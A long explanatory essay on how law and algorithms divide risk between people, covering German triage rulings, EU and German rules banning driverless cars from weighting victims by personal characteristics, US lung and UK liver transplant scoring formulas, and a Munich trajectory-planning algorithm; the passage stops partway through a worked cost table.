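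The court did not decide that doctors have a right to consider age or disability, although that wording could suggest it. Its reasoning, as the Library of Congress explains, was about which parliament may legislate. Freedom of occupation includes a doctor's freedom to choose a treatment, and only a law that is valid in every respect can limit that freedom. The federal parliament had no power to pass this law, because the constitution leaves to the 16 states whatever it does not assign to the federation. The court therefore did not need to examine whether the criteria themselves were acceptable. Two of the eight judges dissented.

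In 2006 the court found that the federal parliament lacked the power to legislate, but it ruled on dignity anyway. In 2025 it again found that parliament lacked the power and went no further, so nobody knows whether a state law with the same criteria would survive a challenge from doctors.

The 2021 ruling still stands, so someone has to legislate. *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), a legal commentary on the Verfassungsblog, complained that the court had first found "the legislature" in breach of its duty and then, four years later, told it that it was not the legislature responsible. The duty now falls mainly on the states, although the court hinted that the federal parliament might still act through the law on contracts between doctors and patients. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people called on the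 states to agree on uniform rules at once. In December 2025, Berlin's government told a Green member of the city's parliament, in reply to her question, that the states were still discussing whether and how to act together (Wahlen, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025).

The states still had no such rules in April 2026, when the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability associations, published its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. The alliance wants a stricter law than the one the court struck down. The law would keep the ban on reallocating beds, explicitly exclude life expectancy and quality of life as criteria, and stop doctors from comparing chances of survival among patients who all have a real prospect of surviving intensive care.

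That last demand would remove the probability term from the formula once a patient had passed a minimum. Suppose 100 pairs of patients compete for 100 free beds, and in each pair one patient has an 80% chance of survival and the other has 40%. Under section 5c, the beds would go to the patients with the 80% chance, and about 80 people would live. If hospitals drew lots within each pair, about 60 would live.

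The alliance worries that doctors underestimate disabled patients' chances, and the 2021 ruling recognised that danger. If the second group's real chance were 75% and doctors had misjudged it as 40%, drawing lots would save about 77 or 78 people instead of 80, a small loss in exchange for treating both groups alike. The case for the stricter rule therefore depends on how bad the estimates are. Where they are reasonably good, the loss of life looks too high, and the alliance's other proposals, such as written reasons and a trained advocate for disabled patients in each hospital, seem a better remedy.

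### From the airliner to the car

In July 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical rules for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired the commission, which included lawyers and philosophers and reported in 2017. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) traces how the commission's rules became law.

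Rule 9 covers accidents that a car can no longer avoid. It forbids "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save two. However, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. The rule also forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved.

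The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries are hard to reconcile because the commission's members disagreed. In part of the report, the commission follows the airliner judgment, arguing that sacrificing an innocent person for others treats that person as a mere instrument, and that nobody owes strangers their life. Elsewhere it points out that a programmer, unlike a minister deciding whether to shoot down a plane, does not know who the victims will be. A program that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later kills, and the commission thought such a program could be compatible with human dignity. It then refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, but suggested that minimising harm might be allowed where all of them are already in danger. It admitted it had reached no consensus and asked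 for more research.

The argument from everyone's interest, which resembles Taurek's concession about shared rescue services, depends on the word "equally". Suppose there are ten million road users and 100 crashes a year in which a car can hit either five people or one. If the cars always hit the five, 500 people die each year and each road user's annual risk of being killed is 50 in a million. If they always hit the one, 100 die and the risk is 10 in a million. Anyone who might be in either position should prefer the second rule.

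Suppose instead that half of these people always cycle alone and the other half always travel in groups of five. The second rule cuts the group travellers' risk from 100 in a million to zero and raises the cyclists' risk from zero to 20 in a million. The total is just as good as before, but the cyclists are worse off and could fairly object that nobody consulted them. Most real road users fall between these extremes because they travel sometimes alone and sometimes in company. The commission's argument is fairly strong for them, and weaker for someone who never uses a car.

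A weight based on age or disability fails this test more clearly, because the people whose lives it counts for less know in advance who they are. This may be why the members agreed on that part of rule 9 but argued about numbers.

### The law on cars

Germany passed its Autonomous Driving Act in July 2021. It added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. In Kirchmair's translation, the system must meet three conditions:

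- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is and put human life first. A dog or a parked van can never outweigh a person.
- If the alternatives all harm human life, the system "does not provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

The act thus includes rule 9's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another. It also imposes no duty to save the larger number of people.

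A decree of June 2022 added a rule that a car may not rank the safety of other road users and bystanders below that of its occupants. Lawyers call it the "Mercedes rule" because the press reported in 2016 that a Mercedes manager had said the company's cars would protect their occupants first.

Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended the same rules to the whole European Union. Manufacturers must meet the requirements in its Annex II to get European approval for a fully automated vehicle. When every option puts someone's life at risk, point 2.1.1.1 forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Point 2.1.1.2 repeats the Mercedes rule in almost the same words. Point 2.1.2 adds that the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

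The regulation covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, as well as cars that park themselves. Until recently, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting that limit for self-parking cars. It changed several definitions and added technical requirements for parking, but it did not change Annex II, so the ban on weighting still applies, including to self-parking cars.

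The European wording is broader than the German in one respect. Section 1e applies when *harm* to life is unavoidable, which suggests a crash that is about to happen, while the regulation refers to unavoidable *risk*. In the patent that Goodall describes, a car moves towards a small car to keep away from a truck, which shifts risk from some people to others even though no crash is about to happen. If the ban covers such cases, it applies to ordinary driving and not only to rare emergencies. That reading fits the text and would make the rule far more important.

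Read literally, the regulation has these consequences for some ways of programming a car:

| What the software does | Under Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|
| Counts a child's death as 2 and an adult's as 1 | Forbidden |
| Counts the life-years each person would lose | Forbidden, because it relies on age |
| Counts a passenger's death as 2 and a pedestrian's as 1 | Forbidden |
| Counts a pedestrian's death as 2 and a passenger's as 1 | Not forbidden |
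| Counts every death as 1 and chooses the path with the fewest | Not expressly addressed |
| Expects a cyclist to suffer worse injuries than a driver | Encouraged |
| Expects an old pedestrian to suffer worse injuries than a young one | Unclear |

The fourth row follows from the one-sided wording of the Mercedes rule. A manufacturer may not count outsiders for less than passengers but may count them for more. A reasonable argument for counting them for more is that passengers chose to ride in the car and are protected by its frame and airbags, but a company that sells cars has little reason to do so.

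### Vulnerability and age

The last two rows of the table show where the ban and the point about vulnerability could conflict. The regulation mentions pedestrians and cyclists as vulnerable road users. Their vulnerability comes from how they are travelling, which is hardly a personal characteristic because it changes from hour to hour. But personal characteristics such as age also make people vulnerable, and an old pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact.

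Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or a 75-year-old, who would have a 30% chance. If the car is programmed to minimize expected deaths and counts every death equally, it will always hit the 30-year-old, and about 10 people will die in 100 such crashes. Under the stricter reading of the ban, the car may not use age at all. If it then hits each pedestrian half the time, about 20 people will die, about 15 of them 75-year-olds.

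Rule 9 would probably exclude the use of age here because it forbids any *distinction*. The German act and the EU regulation forbid *weighting*, and a manufacturer could argue that a better estimate of who will die is not weighting. American regulators accepted a similar argument about ventilators in 2020. German triage law also allowed doctors to consider a condition that affected short-term survival, but not frailty as such.

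The narrow reading is better in principle if the estimates are good, but a car has only a camera image and a fraction of a second, without the blood tests available to a doctor. A rough guess at age, combined with an average death rate for that age, is the kind of stereotype that the 2021 ruling warned about. For now a manufacturer would be wise to treat pedestrians of all ages alike in an emergency, and the Commission could help by clarifying whether manufacturers must do so.

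In September 2020, two years before the regulation, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The experts were concerned that pedestrians and cyclists face more danger than people in cars, and recommended that driverless cars behave differently around them to give them the same level of protection. A car might slow down more or leave a wider gap when passing a bicycle than when passing a van.

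This is a more demanding aim than equal weighting. A car's software can give a cyclist's death as much weight as a driver's and still leave the cyclist in much greater danger, because a bicycle has no crumple zone. The experts wanted to reduce that difference in danger. Point 2.1.2 partly follows their advice, but it says only that the car's strategy *should* take vulnerability into account, whereas the points before it use *shall*. It also sets no measurable level of protection.

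### Five people or one

Kirchmair's main criticism is that the German act leaves out the most debated dilemma, in which a car that can no longer stop will kill five people if it continues and one if it turns. The ban on weighing personal characteristics doesn't resolve this case, because the car has no information about the people except how many there are. The general duty to reduce harm may or may not require the car to turn, and the European regulation's requirement to minimise risks is ambiguous in the same way. Kirchmair argues that, in practice, this leaves the decision to the manufacturers.

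Kirchmair thinks the state has to decide because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges it to protect life, and that every option needs a justification. If the law forbids cars to turn, five people die whom the car could have saved. If the law requires them to turn, the state shares responsibility for the one death that results. If cars choose at random, three people die on average. If the law sets no rule, a company picks one of these options, and the public may never learn which. Code needs more precise instructions than human drivers, so he wants lawmakers to "put numbers in the law".

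He argues that the airliner judgment does not rule this out, for two main reasons. First, shooting down a plane means killing particular people almost for certain, while a car compares probabilities, since the person it steers towards may jump clear or survive. Second, everyone who uses the roads shares their dangers, whereas airline passengers and a stadium crowd share no such risk. Lawmakers can therefore choose a rule for the roads from behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, without knowing who will be in the smaller group.

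Kirchmair also relies on *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), about the Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces pumped gas into the building to overpower the terrorists, also endangering the hostages. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life under Article 2, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages themselves, so the case is a poor match for a car that turns towards a bystander. He concludes that Article 2 neither forbids nor requires a rule that saves the greater number, and that only a new judgment from the Court could settle the question.

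Other lawyers had already argued the opposite. Iris Eisenberger holds that Austria, too, would violate fundamental rights if it let an algorithm choose the option that kills the fewest people. Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege argue that a German law would breach human dignity if it made a car put other people's lives ahead of its occupants'. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, who led the Ethics Commission's group on unavoidable harm, takes a middle position. He regards killing an innocent person as unlawful even if it saves many, but thinks there is still a duty to minimize deaths. He doubts that anyone could keep believing that one life weighs as much as infinitely many if such choices arose in real life.

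The best defence of the act's silence is practical. Under the Ethics Commission's rule 8, a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it in advance. The EU's expert group added that it may be hard for a car to switch from its normal way of reducing risk to a special program for dilemmas. The group did not offer a solution for each possible dilemma and urged governments to involve the public.

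These are good reasons not to write a list of dilemmas and answers into a statute, but weaker reasons to leave out any rule about the number of people at risk. A car that reduces risk in the normal way already treats a likely collision with five people as worse than one with a single person, unless someone has programmed it not to. The engineers have therefore answered Kirchmair's question even if the law doesn't address it, and a short sentence in the act could at least have confirmed or rejected their answer. In the United States, according to Kirchmair, lawmakers had addressed neither question by 2023, at the federal or the state level. Arizona's law, for example, requires a car to reach a safe state if its system fails, but doesn't specify whom the car may endanger.

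### How an authority could find a breach

A ban on weighting is useful only if someone can tell when a manufacturer breaks it. Under the European Commission's regulation, national approval authorities or the technical services that work for them assess each system. The manufacturer must give them an outline of the software architecture, an explanation of the system's logic, the scenarios it chose for testing and the results. It must also declare that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The list of documents in Annex I has no separate entry for any weights the software gives to different people.

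An authority could begin by checking which kinds of people the software distinguishes. If it recognises only "pedestrian" and "cyclist", engineers cannot have written a weight for age or sex into the later stages. But the regulation names wheelchair users among the road users a system might have to detect, because they move differently from people on foot. A car may therefore need to recognise a sign of disability to drive safely, and the authority would have to check how the software uses that information.

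Reading the code would reveal an explicit weight, but it would be much less useful if the manufacturer had trained a neural network on recordings of human drivers. If those drivers swerved more sharply for children than for old men, the network may do the same, even though nobody wrote a weight. The regulation forbids a system to "provide for" weighting, and a manufacturer might argue that this covers only deliberate design. An authority should resist that interpretation, since it would let a company avoid the ban by training a preference instead of programming it.

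The obvious way to detect implicit weights is a paired test in simulation. The tester creates a crash in which the car must hit a person on the left or a person on the right, with everything else symmetrical. If the two people are identical adults, the car should hit each about half the time. The tester then replaces the adult on the left with a child, an old woman or a man in a wheelchair and reruns the scene. If the car now hits the person on the left only 45% of the time, it favours that person. About 800 runs would usually be enough to distinguish 45% from 50%, which is easy in simulation but impossible on the road. If the car always makes the same choice in the same scene, the tester would need to add small random changes in speed and position between runs.

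A difference would not prove a breach, because children are harder to see and may run into the road without looking. A good driver slows down near a school for those reasons, and a car that does the same is responding to the probability of a collision, as it should. To isolate a weight, the tester has to give the simulated child the same movements as the adult and make sure that the car has detected both. If the difference then disappears, the car was probably reacting to behaviour, but if it remains, the manufacturer needs to explain it.

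An authority would learn much less from crash records. The regulation requires a car to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, whether it detected a collision, where and when this happened, and which version of the software was running. It does not require a description of the people nearby or the paths the car rejected. Investigators could establish that a car had swerved into an old man, but they would need the manufacturer's own sensor logs to tell whether a child had been standing on the other side.

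The authority's broader safety test can also miss unequal treatment. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a human driver in comparable conditions. Suppose human drivers would kill 90 adults and 10 children over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet kills 40 adults and 15 children because its cameras often fail to recognise small figures. The fleet passes because total deaths fall from 100 to 55, even though it kills 50% more children. The ban on weighting doesn't clearly apply either, because the software gives every person it detects the same weight. An authority would discover the problem only if it asked for detection and injury rates by age group, which requires collecting data on a characteristic that the car must not weigh.

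## Scores that rank patients for organ transplants

Transplant services already have the data on age that regulators of driverless cars would still need to collect. They record the age, blood type and diagnosis of everyone on a waiting list, who received each organ and how long that person lived afterwards. They also publish at least part of the rule that ranks patients, so outsiders can work out how much a patient's age affects their rank. In the American score for donated lungs, being under 18 earns about a fifth of the available points, because a committee decided to favour children. The British score for livers tends to rank older adults above younger ones, although this was never one of its stated aims.

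### Points for a pair of lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. Until March 2023 it sorted lung patients into 36 classes, largely by distance, blood type and age group, and worked through the classes in order. In an example from *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type came before a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles away whose blood type was compatible but not identical.

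The composite allocation score replaced the classes with a total out of 100, which the network calculates for each pairing of patient and donor. The patient with the highest total gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives each factor's original share of the total and the revised shares that took effect in May 2026.

| What earns points | Original share | Share since May 2026 |
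|---|---|---|
| Short predicted survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long predicted survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Joining the list before age 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

For patients aged 12 and over, statistical models predict how many of the next 365 days the patient would live without a transplant, and how many of the next 1,826 days (five years) with one. Two formulas turn the predictions into points:

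urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − days without a transplant ÷ 365) − 1) ÷ 24

outcome points = 23.61 × days after a transplant ÷ 1,826

The urgency score rises faster as predicted survival shortens. A patient gains about 2.5 points when predicted survival falls from 300 days to 200, but 14.4 points when it falls from 100 days to zero.

Suppose a donor with type O blood leaves a pair of lungs that would suit either of two patients. Maya is 16 and fairly stable. Robert is 62 and would probably die within months without a transplant. Neither has donated an organ, and neither has antibodies or a height that would make matching harder.

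| | Maya | Robert |
|---|---|---|
| Days without a transplant | 330, so 0.36 points | 100, so 9.20 points |
| Days after a transplant | 1,500, so 19.39 points | 1,250, so 16.16 points |
| Blood type | A, so 0.29 points | O, so 4.72 points |
| Under 18 | 18.89 points | 0 points |
| Nautical miles from the donor | 300, so 12.85 points | 120, so 13.14 points |
| Total | 51.78 | 43.22 |

The calculation of Robert's urgency points starts with 1 − 100/365, which is 0.726. Raising 25 to that power gives 10.35. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 24 gives 0.3896, and multiplying that by 23.61 gives Robert 9.20 points.

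Maya gets the first offer. Without the points for children, she would score 32.89 and Robert would rank first. Under the actual scoring, he overtakes her only if his predicted survival without a transplant drops to about 30 days.

The children's weight is also large compared with the points for predicted survival after the operation. An adult would need four more years of predicted survival to earn the same 18.89 points, and the score counts only five years. Having once donated an organ earns as many points as one more year of predicted survival.

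In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works for one of the network's member institutions, wrote that even 15 points would give children an advantage that no adult could overcome, no matter how ill. This overstates the advantage, because Robert can pass Maya even when she has all 18.89 points. Sinha's objection to the age limit is stronger. A patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 keeps the points, but one who joins a day later never gets them. Critics of doubling the value of a statistical life for children objected to the same sudden drop. Sinha would taper the points from the youngest patients to about age 21.

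### How the committee chose the shares

The network's lung committee had researchers translate the old class-based rules into a points score to find out what weights they implied. For adult donors, distance made up 81% of that score, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and the patient's age 4%. Nobody had ever proposed those percentages, and few people would have defended them in public.

The committee then had people compare goals two at a time, and a standard method converted their answers into percentages. The 196 participants generally gave high priority to children, survival with and without a transplant, and patients who are biologically hard to match. They ranked efficiency and past organ donors lower, though participants from the organisations that recover organs did not. The network recruited participants through its own website, meetings and contacts with patient groups, so they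 were not a representative sample of the American public.

Their answers were only a starting point. A national transplant registry simulated four ways of dividing the points. Two were close to the participants' preferences and gave children 31% of the points. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed simulated results and found that raising the children's share above 30% brought children no further benefit. The committee's next six scenarios all gave children 20% and varied the share for distance and the balance between urgency and outcomes. All six had fewer predicted deaths on the waiting list than the old rules.

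The exercise also affected how many years of survival after a transplant the score counts. The committee had planned to count one year, but some participants commented that this was too short. The registry's analysis suggested that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year predictions, and the committee looked at how the change would affect patients of different ages and diagnoses before adopting it. Five years is longer than the period American civil rights officials had favoured in ventilator plans in 2020.

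The proposal was open for public comment for two months in 2021 and went to the network's board that December. None of these steps could prove that 20% was the right share for children. A simulation can estimate how many adults would wait longer if children came first, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Because the committee expressed its decision in exact numbers, Sinha and others could later dispute those numbers.

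### Blood type O and the cost of distance

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of national and multicentre studies, reports that early results show more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after surgery. Short patients and women seem to have better access than before. Studies that compare outcomes before and after the change can't show that the score caused all of these gains, because the supply of donors and the technology for preserving organs were also changing.

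The simulations underestimated the harm to patients with type O blood. These patients normally need an organ from a type O donor, but patients of every other type can accept one too. The old rules had protected type O patients by giving priority to people with the same blood type as the donor, and the new score dropped that priority. Soon after the launch, according to Sinha, transplant rates for type O patients fell noticeably. The network raised their points in September 2023, about six months after the launch.

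The revision in force since May 2026 is more controversial. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network documented that more lungs were going to patients out of the order set by the score, and it linked the timing of this rise to the new system. On 20 November the board used an emergency procedure to raise the share for distance from 10% to 15% and cut every other share in proportion. The board expected the change to shorten journeys and put fewer hospitals at the top of each list, which would make the ranking easier to follow.

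The change was larger than the new shares suggest, because the board also replaced the scale that converts distance into points. A patient 1,000 nautical miles away used to score about 2.8 points less than one beside the donor hospital, and now scores 11.25 points less. Suppose Robert is 1,000 miles from the donor and is competing with a 55-year-old woman who is 50 miles away. She has type A blood and would live 200 days without a transplant and 1,300 of the next 1,826 days with one. Under the previous rules, Robert would have led 39.0 to 31.4. He now trails 33.8 to 35.0, although without the lungs he has half as long to live as she does.

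The board had a real problem, since a published ranking does not protect patients if the people placing organs bypass it. But it changed the score first and invited public comment later, reversing the earlier order. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organisation, wrote to officials in February asking them to clarify the change. Commenters on the network's page cite a further letter from April, signed by 17 patient groups. They say that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change and that initial modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients. An anonymous transplant physician added that out-of-order placements had already fallen back to their level before the score was introduced. If that is right, the case for an emergency measure was weak. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently or replaces it.

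The board had endorsed the points approach for organs in general in 2018, and lungs were the first to switch. The wording of its 2025 resolution covers every active policy that gives points for efficient placement, but the board rewrote the detailed rules only for lungs.

### Five years with and without a new liver

Britain's liver score also starts from predicted survival with and without a transplant, but it subtracts one from the other. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three aims for the scheme: giving livers to the patients who would otherwise die soonest, to those who would live longest afterwards, or to those who would gain the most time. A working group recommended the third in November 2014, according to the allocation policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation. The scheme began in March 2018.

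transplant benefit score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant, both counted over five years

The score ranks most adults waiting for a liver from a donor who died of a brain injury. These livers make up about half of the total, and transplant centres choose who receives the rest. Britain also openly favours children, who are on a separate list that gives them high priority, so the dispute over age concerns adults.

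In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers as saying that they stopped at five years because they had data only for that period. The table shows how the limit affects three invented patients, assuming each patient's risk of death stays the same from year to year.

| | Aged 60 | Aged 30, equally ill | Aged 30, less ill |
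|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival without a transplant | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Average survival with a transplant | 15 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 13 years | 28 years | 26 years |
| Days alive in the next five years without a transplant | 670 | 670 | 1,040 |
| Days alive in the next five years with a transplant | 1,550 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Gain that the score counts | 880 days | 1,010 days | 640 days |

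Over a lifetime, the equally ill 30-year-old would gain 15 years more than the 60-year-old, but the score counts only about 130 days of that difference. The less ill 30-year-old would gain twice as much life as the 60-year-old but ranks 240 days behind, because the score covers only five years and this patient would survive much of that time without a transplant. With these figures, the health service would have to count about 13 years, rather than five, for the less ill 30-year-old to draw level.

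Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is about four and a half years for most groups. The health service wanted the score to measure benefit, so it subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one. Because predicted survival with a transplant varies so little, the score mostly measures need, and it ranks patients in much the same order as how soon they would die without a transplant.

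The limit is only part of the problem, because age is also one of the score's 28 inputs. In 2024 Attia and colleagues calculated scores using the ages and blood tests of patients whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed over two decades. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes the study's main finding. Predicted benefit rose so much with age that older patients too well to join the waiting list would outrank many younger ones with severe and urgent disease.

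Those are calculated rankings, and they don't show how many young people died as a result. Attia and colleagues also reported that after 2018 the death rate became similar across age groups and fewer patients died soon after joining the list. Someone who counts every death equally could see that as a success, because the scheme moved livers towards the patients in most immediate danger. The scheme is harder to defend by the health service's own standard. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the life-years gained from donated livers as well as reduce deaths on the list, but a five-year limit leaves out most of the life-years a young adult stands to gain.

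The official results are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the change, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

### The complaints and the review

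In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had warned the health service that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain, and that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else. The developers kept the limit.

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had found out by accident that a score would determine when she got a liver. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand the score. Her doctors could not override it, and she had no right of appeal. She found an online calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how the score treated younger patients. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority,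 "no matter how ill".

Harrison and other researchers had already found a different fault. The health service used separate statistical models for patients with and without liver cancer, and adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient *raised* their predicted survival without a transplant. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

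Raj and colleagues defended the score in *The Lancet* in 2023. They argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. This summary comes from a reader who criticised the essay by Narayanan and colleagues and who adds, correctly, that the older ranking was also a statistical formula. None of these points addresses the complaint about young adults without cancer.

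The health service updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to help patients with cancer. In May 2023, after its committees discussed the issue, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, although that factor was statistically significant. It was therefore willing to override a statistical result that looked wrong, but it kept the five-year limit and continued to use age.

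By April 2025 the seven patient groups were asking for a review of the age weighting, more credit for years gained after the first five, and a clear explanation of how much each factor counts. They also wanted the score to include quality of life while waiting. One patient, who wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing," had become too ill to work and spent more than three years on the list before receiving a liver at 39.

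The health service was already reviewing the scheme, and its draft recommendations accepted much of the criticism. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often appears in early adulthood, describes them in *NLOS*. The health service proposed that the new score should not include age as an unadjusted variable and should be based on need, including quality of life. It also proposed giving patients a public calculator and a right of appeal. PSC Support complained that the health service had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years.

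The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to put its recommendations into practice. Rowe, a critic of the score who co-authored the 2024 study on age, is now helping to replace it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that statisticians were still studying the recommendations' likely effects in November 2025, and the redesigned score had not been introduced by the start of 2026.

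If the health service removed age from the score, the two equally ill patients in the table would tie. That would satisfy people who, like John Harris, object to ranking patients by age, but not those who believe in fair innings, because the 30-year-old would still get no credit for having lived half as long. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this remedy and would rather collect better data or adjust the formula until the ages of recipients match what the public considers fair. Adjusting the formula in this way would turn the age effect into an explicit weight that someone would have to defend.

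### What publication did and did not prevent

Both scores count five years of survival after a transplant, but this limit disadvantages young adults in Britain and older adults in the United States. The American formula gives points for survival after the operation without subtracting survival before it, which favours younger patients because they usually live longer afterwards. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, complained in May 2026 that this already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage. Someone had to run patients through the formulas and compare the totals to find either effect, because a list of inputs would not have revealed it.

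The lung network made that easy by publishing its formulas and an interactive tool for testing different shares. British patients had to rely on a calculator that outside researchers built, and in 2025 their charities still found the weights unclear. But patients had identified the cause of the age effect before the scheme began and had no way to make anyone act on it, so secrecy does not explain why the effect lasted so long. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote on liver policy to each transplant centre and one to a representative for children. It gives patients and young adults no vote of their own. The health service has since recruited patient partners for its advisory groups, and according to Manas's bulletin, the groups' meetings are now valid only if patient partners are present.

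American patients could read every formula but could not stop the 2025 change, which a board imposed over the reported objection of its own experts. Because the formulas were public, they could show which patients would lose points and how many. The next dispute may be harder to settle with evidence. The network plans to track deaths and transplants by blood type, height, region and diagnosis, but its draft list of measures has only two age groups, adults and children. Those figures would not show whether the greater weight on distance leads to more deaths among patients over 60, as the Tampa doctors fear.

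## How a driverless car's planner divides risk between people

A driverless car's trajectory planner, like a transplant service, turns predictions about people into numbers and acts on the total. But the car has only a fraction of a second and an uncertain view of the street, while a transplant service knows each patient's age and diagnosis before it ranks them. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, suggested that engineers might start from the value-of-life estimates that medicine and transplant services use. In 2022, the European ban on weighting people by personal characteristics ruled out copying the age terms in those estimates.

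### From possible paths to a choice

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, describe a planner whose code anyone can read. It repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many paths that the car could follow and estimates the risk each path poses to each person nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path drops to a lower level if, for example, it exceeds a maximum acceptable risk.
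3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that has any.
4. The car follows the cheapest path for one time step, and the planner starts again.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of a serious injury, which depends heavily on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed:

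speed change for A = closing speed × B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass)

If a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg car meet head-on at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the lighter car's speed changes by 40 km/h and the heavier car's by 20 km/h. The researchers used American crash records to estimate the harm from such speed changes, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life.

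If at least one path is valid, the planner adds up the costs of risk, discomfort and delay for each, so it can choose a slightly riskier path because it is quicker. If no path is valid, it considers only risk. The limit on acceptable risk can stop the car from overtaking a cyclist when it could safely stay behind, but the researchers did not propose a value for that limit.

### Four principles in one sum

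The risk cost combines four terms:

risk cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

- Total risk is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of people.
- Inequality is the average gap between two people's risks, taken over every pair.
- Worst harm is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
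- Responsibility is the part of the risk that the planner attributes to people's own conduct or vehicles.

The w's are weights on principles, not people. Suppose a car with one passenger must pass between a cyclist and an oncoming car carrying only its driver. The table uses invented figures, equal weights and a γ of 10, and it leaves out responsibility.

| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the oncoming car |
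|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 1% × 0.6 = 0.0060 | 0 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0 | 1% × 0.35 = 0.0035 |
| Risk to the other driver | 0 | 1% × 0.35 = 0.0035 |
| Total risk term | 0.0020 | 0.0023 |
| Inequality term | 0.0040 | 0.0023 |
| Worst harm term | 0.0060 | 0.0000 |
| Risk cost | 0.0120 | 0.0047 |

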